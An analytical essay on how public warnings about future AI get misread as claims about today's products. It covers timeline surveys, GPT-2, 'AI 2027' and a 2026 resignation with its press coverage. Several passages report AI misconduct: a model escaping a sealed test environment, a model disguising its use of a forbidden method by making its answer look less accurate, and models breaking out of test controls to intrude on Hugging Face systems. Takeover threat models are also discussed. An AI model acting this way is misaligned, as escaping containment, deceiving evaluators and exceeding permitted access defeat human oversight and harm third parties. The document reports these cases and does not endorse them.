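The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of a panel of AI experts and of forecasters with outstanding records. It defined AGI as an AI on sale to the public that costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

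The panelists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and when that would happen if it did. The median expert gave it an 80% chance, with a median year of 2050 if it happened. The superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI comes this century, a condition that the summary "experts expect AGI by 2050" would leave out. Someone with the median expert's views would give AGI an 80% chance of coming this century and half that, 40%, of coming by 2050. Under the same condition, the experts also gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2065, so this person's overall median would fall in the late 2050s. That date would be when experts agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it arrives.

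The panel also forecast a much more concrete milestone, the year when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster said 2028, and a group from the general public said 2037. The public expected slower progress than the experts on this question, although the AIMS respondents had expected AGI within two years. The two public groups were different people surveyed in different years, but the contrast suggests that the AIMS respondents did not have anything very specific in mind when they forecast AGI.

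Some of the experts' forecasts may already be too slow. Respondents expected AI to manage tasks of about 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but before the survey closed, METR had measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. The experts also answered months before METR reported the acceleration at Anthropic.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's staff expect much faster AI progress than the American public does. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Part of the gap on work must come from differences between their jobs, since AI can already write a lot of software but can't yet clean a hotel room. The staff also know things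 the public doesn't, though people who expect enormous progress from AI are more likely to take a job at Anthropic.

A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), adds that the researchers questioned 10,980 members of the public and 1,334 staff in August, and that the two groups largely agreed on what AI could do at the time. They disagreed about the next four years, which could lead people to hear a warning about future AI as a claim about today's products even when the speaker gives a clear date. If an Anthropic engineer warns about AI in 2030, he may be picturing a machine that makes great scientific discoveries. A listener who expects little to change by 2030 will picture something like the chatbot she has now and wonder why he is worried.

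### When "future" includes "soon"

In her April 2025 essay *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, Toner recalls that it used to be bold to suggest that human-level AI might arrive before 2050. She cites a 2016 post that argued, in 8,500 words, for a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. People with "long" timelines replied that there was no evidence advanced AI would arrive in the next 30 years or so, and that everyone should work on present problems such as bias and surveillance.

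In 2020, the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. By February 2026, forecasters there gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Both dates were two years later than they had been a year before. But *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, which tracks individual forecasters, found that everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

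What counts as a long timeline has changed too. Forethought gives Erdil as a good example of someone with long timelines, because his median estimate for the full automation of remote work was 2045, 20 years away. By the standards Toner describes, that would once have been close to a short timeline.

This change has been greatest among people who follow AI closely. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Toner's essay described someone asking a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them. They laughed and replied, "not in our lifetimes". The commenter acknowledged that the physicists might not know the latest AI, but thought that people in technology might know just as little about physics.

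Even speakers who refuse to give a date now tend to allow that powerful AI could arrive soon. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on their book's website, Soares and Yudkowsky note that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and that it did so in July of that year. They take such surprises as a reason not to assume that smarter-than-human AI is decades off.

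A forecaster who agrees with the Metaculus figures can therefore call AGI a future technology and also say that it might come soon. If she tells a neighbour "I don't mean ChatGPT, I mean a future system", he will know which system she means but not when she expects it. He might guess 2029 or 2060, and she thinks both are possible. Before ChatGPT, he could usually have assumed that "future" meant decades away.

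## Product launches and a scenario title taken as tests of the warnings

A listener who doesn't know when a warning should come true can check it against the latest AI product. At a New York Times conference in late 2024, the journalist Kevin Roose said that people were starting to discount the warnings because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". That is a fair objection to anyone who said those systems would end the world. Finding out who did requires checking the original warnings for the system, event and date each person named.

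### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. It could write a page of coherent prose, though it usually needed a few tries and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI released only a version about 8% of the full size. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it said it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, or produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

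OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was about an existing product, so people who heard it that way were right. But the harms it warned of were already familiar from the internet. OpenAI did not suggest that GPT-2 might escape human control or kill anyone.

The next day, Cockburn (2019) reported the news for The Independent in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*. OpenAI's announcement doesn't contain the words "too dangerous to release". The phrase is a defensible summary, since the company did hold the model back for fear of harm, and Cockburn gave its reasons further down. But the headline makes a tentative decision sound settled and doesn't say what the danger was. A reader in 2019 might have guessed fake news, while a reader today who has heard that AI could kill everyone may guess something much worse.

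The phrase also leaves out what OpenAI expected of larger and later models, a subject it came back to each time it released a bigger version:

| 2019 | Largest version released | What OpenAI said about larger or later models |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Its safety and security concerns "may grow over time" |
| May | 355 million | The risk of misuse is substantially higher for the full model |
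| August | 774 million | The problems of large models will grow |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Misuse becomes more likely if the text gets more reliable and coherent |

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. OpenAI began to call this a "staged release" in May. MIT Technology Review described that as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance, and in February the company had indeed promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months.

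The evidence that emerged in the meantime was mixed. In August OpenAI reported a study in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. Although a person had selected the samples, the result suggests that the worry about fake news had some basis. But OpenAI had by then spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, so withholding it was achieving less and less. When OpenAI released the full version in November, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

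The phrase "too dangerous" had caught on by then, and Slashdot took its headline, *OpenAI Has Published the Text-Generating AI it Said Was Too Dangerous*, from The Verge. Futurism reported OpenAI's warning about better text generators, but seven years later The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* opens with the quotation "too dangerous to release" and attributes it to OpenAI. In The Guardian's *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story* (2026), the researcher John Thickstun recalls that the company declared GPT-2 "too risky to release" and that the risks seemed overblown to him at the time.

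OpenAI has also changed its account of why it was cautious with GPT-2. *How we think about safety and alignment* presents that caution as practice for AGI. It says the company used to expect AGI to arrive in one sudden leap, and so treated the systems of the day with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Miles Brundage, a co-author of the 2019 announcement who later led OpenAI's policy research, objected strongly. In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) quotes his answer to how much of the caution rested on that view of AGI: "None of it."

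Brundage was defending his own work, but the 2019 text supports him. It doesn't mention AGI, and every harm it lists is something a person might do with GPT-2 or a somewhat better model. It treats the decision as practice for later ones, which gives OpenAI's version some basis, but practising for better text generators isn't the same as practising for AGI. It is unsurprising that outsiders misread the warning when OpenAI itself can give two accounts of what it was about.

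GPT-2's uneventful release counts against the fear that people would misuse GPT-2. In hindsight OpenAI was probably too cautious, although The Decoder suggests that the harms failed to appear partly because similar models were already available. The release is very weak evidence about the other half of the warning, that misuse would grow as models improved. In 2024 Jack Clark, another co-author of the announcement, said that well-founded forecasts of AI risks do come true at some point, but that forecasters have "a poor record" on when, at what scale and how severely (quoted in Willison 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). He thus concedes errors about the threat itself as well as its timing, because severity is part of the threat claim.

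### The letter and the statement of 2023

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The request therefore concerned the next generation of products. But one of the letter's most alarming questions was about "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", for which it gave no specific date.

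Reuters correctly described the letter in the first sentence of its report as a call to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories wanted time to develop shared safety protocols. They were not predicting that GPT-5 would end civilisation, just as a council that closes a bridge for inspection isn't predicting that the next car will bring it down. A reader could still conclude that they were by combining the letter's call for a pause with its warning about civilisation. That inference isn't foolish, because people rarely ask for an emergency stop if they are confident that the next step is safe.

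Some proposals from that year did cover products already in use. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, defined a class of models by the amount of computation used to train them, from 10^23 to 10^26 arithmetic operations. It wanted their developers to commit to pausing, or even withdrawing, any model they couldn't prove "absolutely trustworthy". By Epoch AI's estimate, the lower limit was already exceeded by Llama 2-70B, which Meta had made freely available in the summer before the proposal came out. Anyone who took the proposal to be about existing AI was right, although it set out a strict rule and didn't forecast disaster.

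The second famous warning of 2023 came in May, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Of the five elements of a complete warning, the statement specifies only the event. "AI" could mean any system, and the statement gives no condition, probability or date. The comparison may also suggest that the danger already exists, since pandemics and nuclear weapons do.

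The New York Times gave the warning a loose time frame, reporting that the technology "might one day" threaten humanity. The BBC's headline, "Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn", specified neither a time nor a particular system. Neither outlet presented the statement as a claim about chatbots. Readers who thought of ChatGPT made that connection themselves, much like the passer-by who sees Stop AI's poster.

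Some listeners also assumed an earlier date than the warning gave. In 2023 Hinton estimated that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. By early 2025 critics were already accusing him of crying wolf.

### GPT-5

GPT-5 was one of the systems the 2023 letter would have postponed. When OpenAI released it in August 2025, it disappointed many people who had expected a great leap. Lovely's MIT Technology Review article quotes two White House advisers who drew broad conclusions from this. David Sacks wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", and Sriram Krishnan wrote that the notion of imminent AGI was "effectively proven wrong".

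Krishnan's claim is about a timeline, and a disappointing launch is evidence about timelines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be on a fast path, with a 60% chance of AGI by 2028, or a slow path, with a 10% chance. Her overall estimate for AGI by 2028 is then 35%. She also thinks a disappointing GPT-5 has a 20% chance on the fast path and a 50% chance on the slow one. After such a launch, she should lower the fast path to about 29% and AGI by 2028 to about 24%, which is a substantial change but far from proof.

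Sacks made a broader claim. He argued that the "doomers" had based their warnings on a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself and leave its rivals far behind, whereas the top models performed about equally well. Their similar performance is relevant to fears that depend on rapid self-improvement, but in August 2025 AI was not yet doing most of the research at the leading companies, so the idea had hardly been tested. The launch gave almost no information about how a superintelligence would treat people.

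AI progress did not stall after GPT-5, either. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it at first gave only to selected partners because of its skill at hacking. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the 2026 US Mathematical Olympiad, where Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had scored 42.3%. It also reports that on a test using security flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, while Opus 4.6 had produced only two in several hundred attempts. Neither comparison is with GPT-5, but both models came out within about eight months of it. The acceleration that METR reported in the autumn is further evidence that progress continued. Krishnan was right that AGI didn't arrive in 2025, but anyone who took the GPT-5 launch as a sign of a long slowdown soon had reason to reconsider.

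Critics and supporters who want evidence about the danger, rather than the date, would do better to look at how new models behave. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview describes an earlier version that escaped a sealed test environment, got onto the internet and posted details of how it had done so. In another case, the model came across an answer by a forbidden method, then tried to make its own answer look less accurate to avoid suspicion.

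According to the same report, such behaviour was rarer in the final version than in Opus 4.6, and Anthropic called the final version the best-aligned model it had released. It also said that the model's failures are more serious when they do occur, because the model is more capable. Soares and Yudkowsky could cite the escape, and Barnett and colleagues could cite the improvement. Both arguments would at least address the conditional risk, on which the disappointment over GPT-5 had little bearing.

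### "AI 2027"

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a detailed story about the next few years. In it, AI takes over AI research in 2027 and soon far exceeds its makers. In one of the story's two endings, people slow down in time and survive. In the other, the AI kills everyone, though not until 2030.

Many readers took the year in the scenario's title as the authors' prediction. In the summer of 2025, people on an online forum asked whether the authors had really thought the timeline was that short or had picked a year close enough to frighten people. "Yes, I honestly thought the timeline was that short," Kokotajlo replied. He added that he now gave an even chance by the end of 2028, and that his timelines had lengthened by about a year over the past year.

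Somebody then asked Kokotajlo whether the scenario still reflected his opinion when it came out. He answered that the draft was finished in December 2024 and that months of editing followed. He said a footnote on the front page described the authors' median dates for AGI as "somewhat longer than 2027". He had also mentioned his slightly longer timelines in interviews, including the first one, with Roose.

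The two answers can both be true. If his median had moved back a year to the end of 2028, it was around the end of 2027 while he and his colleagues were working on the scenario. By publication his median was 2028, but 2027 was still the most likely single year. So the authors chose a date that at least one of them believed in, and kept it after his median had moved. They could reasonably have changed the title or put the footnote's contents somewhere more prominent.

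His forecasts have moved a good deal since:

| When | Kokotajlo's forecast | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 (implied by his reply) | Even chance by about the end of 2027 | AGI |
| April 2025, at publication | Median of 2028 | AGI |
| Summer 2025 | Even chance by the end of 2028 | AGI |
| January 2026 | Median at the end of 2030 | AGI |
| Autumn 2026 | 2027, where he had earlier given an even chance before 2029 | Superhuman AI researcher |
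| Late 2026 | 2027 | Superintelligence |

The rows don't all concern the same system. But a superintelligence could do whatever AGI could, so the last forecast implies that he now expects AGI by 2027 as well. After a year and a half of revisions, his forecast has returned to the year in the title.

The January 2026 revision got a good deal of attention. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo and his collaborators were "backpedaling". Much of the article is fair. It explains that 2027 was never as certain as many people had assumed, mentions the ending in which humanity survives, and notes that Kokotajlo had always denied that the scenario was a prophecy.

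Two of the five elements still changed. The probability changed because eWeek wrote that the authors' "central estimate" at publication was 2027. Most readers will take that to mean the median, but Kokotajlo's median was already 2028. The AI Futures Project complained that other newspapers had made much the same mistake.

A line above the article also changed the event being forecast, describing a "Leading AI Doomsayer" rethinking "the Timeline for Humanity's End". The revised forecast was about when AI would be able to do AI research by itself, in the early 2030s, and when superintelligence might follow, around 2034. The article says further down that the update did not try to predict whether or when AI would destroy humanity. A reader who saw only the line above the article would think that a predicted date for the end of the world had been postponed.

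The title *AI 2027* had little to do with the near-term reading, because the AI Futures Project did mean the near future. A few months after publication, the group wrote that it expected AI to start rapidly improving itself in "the next 2 - 10 years". It also accepted, with some reservations, that the public saw its members as the people who think AI will be fast. Under a different title, readers would still have concluded, correctly, that the group expected enormous changes soon.

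The title probably did much more to make the forecast sound precise. A range of two to ten years from mid-2025 runs from 2027 to 2035, but "AI 2027" names only the earliest year. The title also appeared wherever the scenario was mentioned, while the footnote appeared only on the website. Calling it "AI 2028", after the median, wouldn't have helped much, since any single year would have looked like a deadline, and the same headlines could have followed when the median moved to 2030.

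The story's form is also partly responsible. A scenario has to date its events, and a reader who has followed the characters through 2027 may remember it as a forecast whatever the cover says. To separate the two effects, a researcher could give people the same scenario under titles with and without a year, then ask them what it predicts. Until someone does this, we can only guess how much the title contributes to the misunderstanding.

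If 2027 passes without anything of the kind, people who never gave that date may lose credibility along with Kokotajlo, as Toner fears.

### How common is the misreading?

These cases are a bad sample because they are famous. People retell the GPT-2 story partly because it is funny that a company worried about a program that wrote about fires burning under water, but they rarely mention the times a reporter described a warning accurately and readers understood it. Using well-known misunderstandings to show that warnings get misunderstood would be circular.

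The cases show that the shift from a warning about future AI to a claim about today's products can happen at different stages. Headline writers shortened the GPT-2 announcement, and OpenAI later described it differently. The extinction statement was vague as originally written. Roose, Sacks and Krishnan were commenting on whether events had borne out the warnings, so their remarks are evidence of how people judge warnings as well as how they understand them. The cases don't show what ordinary readers thought, because someone can ignore a misleading headline, or read an accurate report and still picture their own chatbot.

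To measure how often the press changes a warning, researchers could collect every news report of an AI warning in a given year, pick 400 at random, and have two people compare each with the speaker's original words. They would check whether the system, event, condition, probability and date matched. A sample that size would estimate the share of reports that changed any one element to within about five percentage points. The headline and the article would need separate scores, since Cockburn's headline and his later paragraphs would score differently. Reports of warnings that did name the next year or two would have to stay in the sample, and a report that repeated such a date correctly should count as accurate, however alarming it was.

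## A resignation in September 2026, followed from post to headline

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a thread on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put the thread at over 110 million views the next day, and Fortune (2026) put it at over 150 million the day after that. Journalists, broadcasters and critics retold it, and some of them changed what he had said. Because the thread was short and public, their versions are easy to check against his original words.

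### The original posts

Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and denied that this was a marketing stunt. He accused both companies of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence" and suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Two colleagues backed him that evening in posts that Axios quotes in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). They were Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), and Samuel Marks, who leads its research on supervising very capable AI. The next day, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explained why he was joining and gave a warning of his own, without mentioning Coxon.

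| Speaker | System | Event | Probability | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | "AI"; elsewhere in the thread, self-improving superintelligence | Everyone dies | None ("could") | By the end of the decade |
| Hubinger | "AI"; in a follow-up post, superintelligence | Everyone dies | More than 10% | Within the next decade |
| Marks | AI developers' "technology" | Extinction, or something similarly bad | None ("could") | In the next few years |
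| Christiano | Superintelligence | Humanity permanently loses control, and most people could die | 4%, then 15% | Within one year, then within three |

Coxon's sentence is about what his colleagues believe, so it could be accurate even if all of them are wrong about AI. Like the generic sentences that psychologists study, it also doesn't specify how many people it covers. Nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to help slow AI down, but someone can sign that letter without expecting anyone to die by 2030.

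Hubinger's reply makes the two dates easy to confuse. His 10% estimate covers the ten years to September 2036, while "the end of the decade" means the end of 2029 or, on a looser count, 2030. But he began by calling Coxon correct, which suggests he agrees that AI could kill everyone this decade.

The gap matters because the risk by 2030 is only part of the risk by 2036. Hubinger's figure for 2030 could be far below 10% or well above it, because "more than 10%" has no upper limit and he didn't say how he would spread the risk over the ten years.

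### Eleven retellings

Most headlines from large outlets left out the probability. Scientific American's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall) and Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) included neither a probability nor a date. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* also had no date, though "could grow" at least implies a later and more capable system. The full headline of Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* ends with "within next decade", so it reported both the probability and the date correctly.

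Local stations reused stories from CNN and the Associated Press. KEYT ran *‘Gambling with our lives’*, a CNN report by Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, and ABC7 ran the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon also gave television interviews. CNN's Anderson Cooper 360° advertised one in a post on X that The Daily Wire (2026) reproduced, and *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026) accompanied another, with the talk-show host Megyn Kelly.

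The last two articles in the sample come from smaller outlets. Novara Media published *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (Williamson, 2026), and Auton AI News published *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026).

| Retelling | System | Event | Probability | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox Business, headline | AI | Everyone dies | Over 10% | Within the next decade |
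| CBS News, headline | AI that has grown smarter | Kills "us" | "Could" | None |
| Hall, headline | AI | Extinction | None | None |
| Chivers, headline | None | Extinction | None | None |
| Gold and colleagues, on Hubinger | AI | Everyone dies | Under 10% | Over the next decade |
| ABC7, summary | AI | A threat to human life | "Could" | By the end of the decade |
| Axios, first sentence | Out-of-control AI | Destroys humans | "Could" | This decade |
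| Anderson Cooper 360°, post | AI that makes itself more intelligent | "A deadly technology" | None | None |
| Megyn Kelly's site, on Hubinger | Superintelligence, with low risk from today's models | Everyone dies | Over 10% | Within the next decade |
| Williamson, headline | AI | Everyone dies | "Could" | Within a decade |
| Chen, headline | AI | Kills "us" | 10% | By 2030 |

This sample is too small and hand-picked to show how often reporters make each kind of change. It shows that a careful report can have an alarming headline. The headline on Megyn Kelly's site is about AI wiping out the human race, but the article is the most complete retelling in the table.

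### How the words changed

Chen's headline contains the clearest error. It attributes to Coxon a probability he never gave. The number comes from Hubinger, but the headline drops his "more than" and replaces his ten years with Coxon's end of the decade. None of the four insiders had made the resulting claim. The article itself attributes the 10% to Hubinger and gives the right period, so anyone who read past the headline could have spotted the mistake. Chen also put the words "no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" in quotation marks. Hubinger had written that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan", which is a little more hopeful. Auton AI News is an obscure site and a poor authority on the subject, but its page is a useful example because both halves of the headline are easy to trace.

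Williamson's headline has the opposite error. It quotes Coxon as saying "Within a Decade" when he wrote "by the end of the decade", which moves his date about six years later. The article quotes him correctly. The headline writer may have borrowed Hubinger's period or thought the two phrases meant the same thing. The change makes the danger more distant, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to alarm readers, and carelessness probably causes some of these mistakes.

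CNN misreported the probability. Hubinger had typed ">10%", but Gold and colleagues reported that he thought the chance was under 10%, presumably because somebody misread the sign. A reader of their story could conclude that Anthropic's head of alignment research thought the risk might be 1%. Fortune (2026) spelled out the sign as "greater than" in its report on the resignation.

Axios began its story by reporting that all three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade". That is right for Coxon and close enough for Marks, but Hubinger gave a period of ten years. The story then quotes all three posts, and another Axios article published the same day gives Hubinger's period correctly. Accuracy can vary within one outlet on the same day, so a reader who wants to know what somebody predicted has to check the particular sentence rather than rely on the outlet's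 reputation.

The other changes were to the event. In the summary of the Associated Press story on ABC7's site, developers fear a threat to human life, a phrase broad enough to cover a faulty car. But the summary attributes the belief to "some developers", which is more cautious than Coxon's own wording and probably more accurate.

Chivers presented Christiano as one of the pioneers backing a warning of human extinction. Christiano had written about a permanent loss of control after which "most people could die". That would be horrifying, but some people would survive. The more accurate version was again in smaller type, in the summary under Chivers's headline, which quotes Christiano's phrase about loss of control.

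### Which AI Hubinger meant

Hubinger's first post mentioned superintelligence only when he described Anthropic's lack of a plan for it. The most widely repeated part was "AI could kill all humans", which readers could easily apply to Claude because his company sells it. He soon added a second post, in which NDTV quotes him as writing that "the risk from present models is low" and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

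This second post corrects the product reading, and several outlets carried the post. Megyn Kelly's site included it, as did City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. When CNN asked Anthropic for a comment, the company pointed to the same post, and Gold and colleagues summarised it. But none of the headlines in the table mentions today's models, so people who read only headlines could not tell that Hubinger had ruled those models out as the main danger.

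The day after the resignation, the computer scientist Cal Newport published a more elaborate interpretation of Hubinger's warning as a claim about today's products. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he told readers that Hubinger was "really referring to" a program he called an LLM-powered agent. Such a program describes its goal and situation to a language model, asks what to do next, carries out the answer and repeats the process. Millions of software developers use agents like this without much trouble. Newport thought Hubinger probably meant a reckless version, with hacking tools, few safety checks, a language model without its usual refusals, and permission to run for days without supervision.

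Agents of that kind already exist. In July OpenAI's models got around the controls on a cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Hall, Coxon told WIRED that incidents like this had helped prompt him to speak out, though he stressed the problem was broader. Newport therefore had a reason to connect the warning with these agents. But in his follow-up post, Hubinger treated current agents as a step towards the system he feared, much as Soares and Yudkowsky treat chatbots.

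Newport substituted one system for the other because he doesn't believe that LLM-powered agents can become superintelligent on their own. He described the warning in terms of the machines he thought the companies could build. A critic is entitled to argue that these are the only machines worth worrying about, but that is a disagreement with Hubinger, and readers could easily have mistaken it for an explanation of what Hubinger meant.

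Hall's article handles the difference better. It reports that Coxon and Hubinger thought the recent break-ins looked like early signs of a possible catastrophe, while security specialists saw a faster version of an old problem. One of the specialists, Artem Dinaburg of the company Trail of Bits, recommended better security practices for agents that access systems they shouldn't. He declined to predict the future and readily admitted that alignment looks much harder than his own work. His advice could be right for today's agents without being evidence against a warning about superintelligence.

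### Reports that were right about "soon"

Coxon said that what he feared could happen this decade. An outlet that gave his date as the end of the decade was accurate, even if its report was alarming, and so was a reader who concluded that he feared something within about four years. That reading is wrong only when someone attributes the date to a person who gave a different one, or changes "could" to "will".

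In a second essay, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport writes that the Anthropic employees expect danger "in the next few years" and not in some distant future. That is right about Marks, who had used those exact words, but wrong about Hubinger, who had allowed ten years.

Axios made the reverse mistake when it reassured readers that "nobody is warning AI is an imminent high-level threat". The statement agrees with Hubinger if it refers only to the models on sale in September. But it is hard to reconcile with Marks's timeframe of a few years if it is meant to cover all the warnings. Christiano also wrote, on the day the article appeared, that there was a meaningful risk of losing control "in the very near term".

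Christiano's figures also show how much detail "near term" can hide. If the risk were 4% in each of three years, the total would be

1 − 0.96³ ≈ 11.5%

He gave 15%, so he must have thought the second and third years were more dangerous than the first, at nearly 6% each if he thought those two years equally risky. This fits his reasoning that AI would be able to do all the work of AI research in anywhere from several months to several years, as he expected, and that superintelligence could follow within about six months.

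He warned readers that these numbers expressed his subjective beliefs and did not come from a model that produces stable estimates. By mid-November he put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year at about 10%, as Constantin reported, up from 4% in September. Anyone who accurately quoted the 4% in late November would have understated his current view.

Chen's headline is false because it misreports Coxon and Hubinger, but its numbers are within the range of what serious people were saying that week. Christiano had just given a 15% chance of losing control by September 2029, a higher probability and an earlier date than the headline's, though for a less deadly event.

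### Two replies

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus watched Coxon tell Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, Marcus (2026) wrote that he thought Coxon was in a position to describe what people at the two companies believed, though presumably not all of them did. He was much less confident that these people understood how the world works outside their technical speciality.

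Coxon wrote that AI *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade. Marcus replied in the title of his essay that it is *not going to*, which denies a prediction Coxon had not made. Even someone who gives extinction a 10% chance by 2036 would be at least 90% confident that Marcus's prediction for 2030 is right. Marcus does disagree with Coxon in the body of the essay, where he tells readers that they don't need to worry about the scenario at all.

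Some of his reasons are about timing. He doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over the world now or will be "anytime soon", and he notes that they aren't superintelligent yet. But he adds that superintelligence will presumably come eventually, so these reasons don't rule out a later danger.

His other reasons concern the threat itself, and would apply as well in 2090 as in 2030. Marcus argues that even if a superintelligence existed and wanted to take over, somebody would still have to explain how it would go on to kill every human being, and he has never seen a convincing explanation. He found the extinction scenario in Soares and Yudkowsky's book weak. He also thinks that "doomers" underestimate people and know nothing about war, although they are imagining the largest war in history.

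Marcus has a point about extinction, because killing every last person is much harder than defeating humanity. His argument is weaker against Christiano, whose catastrophe leaves survivors, and Marks, who allowed for outcomes "similarly bad" to extinction. The demand for a detailed route is also questionable, since a spectator can be confident that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without knowing which moves will do it. That comparison may not hold for a conflict with a superintelligence, because people might be able to shut it down, which a chess player can't do to an opponent.

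In his second essay, Newport identifies the system correctly and then argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can't build it. "We have no idea how to create such machines," he writes, adding that they may not even be possible. If they are, he thinks they are many technical innovations away and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. His argument is about whether and when superintelligence will arrive, and who could build it. It lowers the probability of a catastrophe by any given year, but it doesn't change the risk if superintelligence is built.

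Newport's argument is weakest on recursive self-improvement. The companies hope that AI will make the missing innovations itself, and he dismisses this as an old science-fiction idea that futurists have promoted since the 1960s, but its age doesn't make it wrong. Christiano thinks six months of fully automated AI research could bring more algorithmic progress than the years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, though he calls the existing evidence very uncertain.

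One reader replied to Newport that the best models had scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult reasoning test, early in 2026 and had completely solved it by September. Another objected that such tests check narrow knowledge and reveal little about raw intelligence. About two months later, METR estimated that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress. This estimate bears more directly on the dispute because it concerns research itself. It makes Newport's confidence harder to defend, but it doesn't show that the process will lead to superintelligence.

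Newport still wants the government to intervene. He expects companies pursuing superintelligence to cause more incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, and he thinks they could stop developing their most reckless agents with almost no loss of projected revenue. Coxon wants to slow the same companies down because he fears they will succeed in building superintelligence.

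## The view that the warnings are advertising

Coxon told his readers that the warning was "not a marketing stunt". A month later Michael Serazio (2026), who chairs the communication department at Boston College, replied in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a message can be both a warning and an advertisement. He accepts that the risks can be real. But OpenAI and Anthropic both hope for trillion-dollar stock-market flotations, and he thinks companies worth that much have to be selling something enormously powerful. "And what could be more powerful than an extinction-level technology?" he asks. He considers the talk of doom part of the sale, "intentional or not".

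Marx (2026) is less forgiving in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, which puts the message down to the companies' desire for money. The charge is several years old. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reports that the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff wrote, after an earlier extinction warning, that the people behind it were essentially shouting "hold me back!", which people do to seem dangerous.

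Richard Seymour gives a more detailed version in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. Researchers may find it convenient to describe a model's regular behaviour as a goal, but in his view the alarm comes from treating that goal as a real cause, which could give rise to further goals such as avoiding shutdown. He calls the warnings "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined and defined as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A critic produces criti-hype by accepting a seller's claims about a product's power and changing only the predicted consequences from wonderful to terrible.

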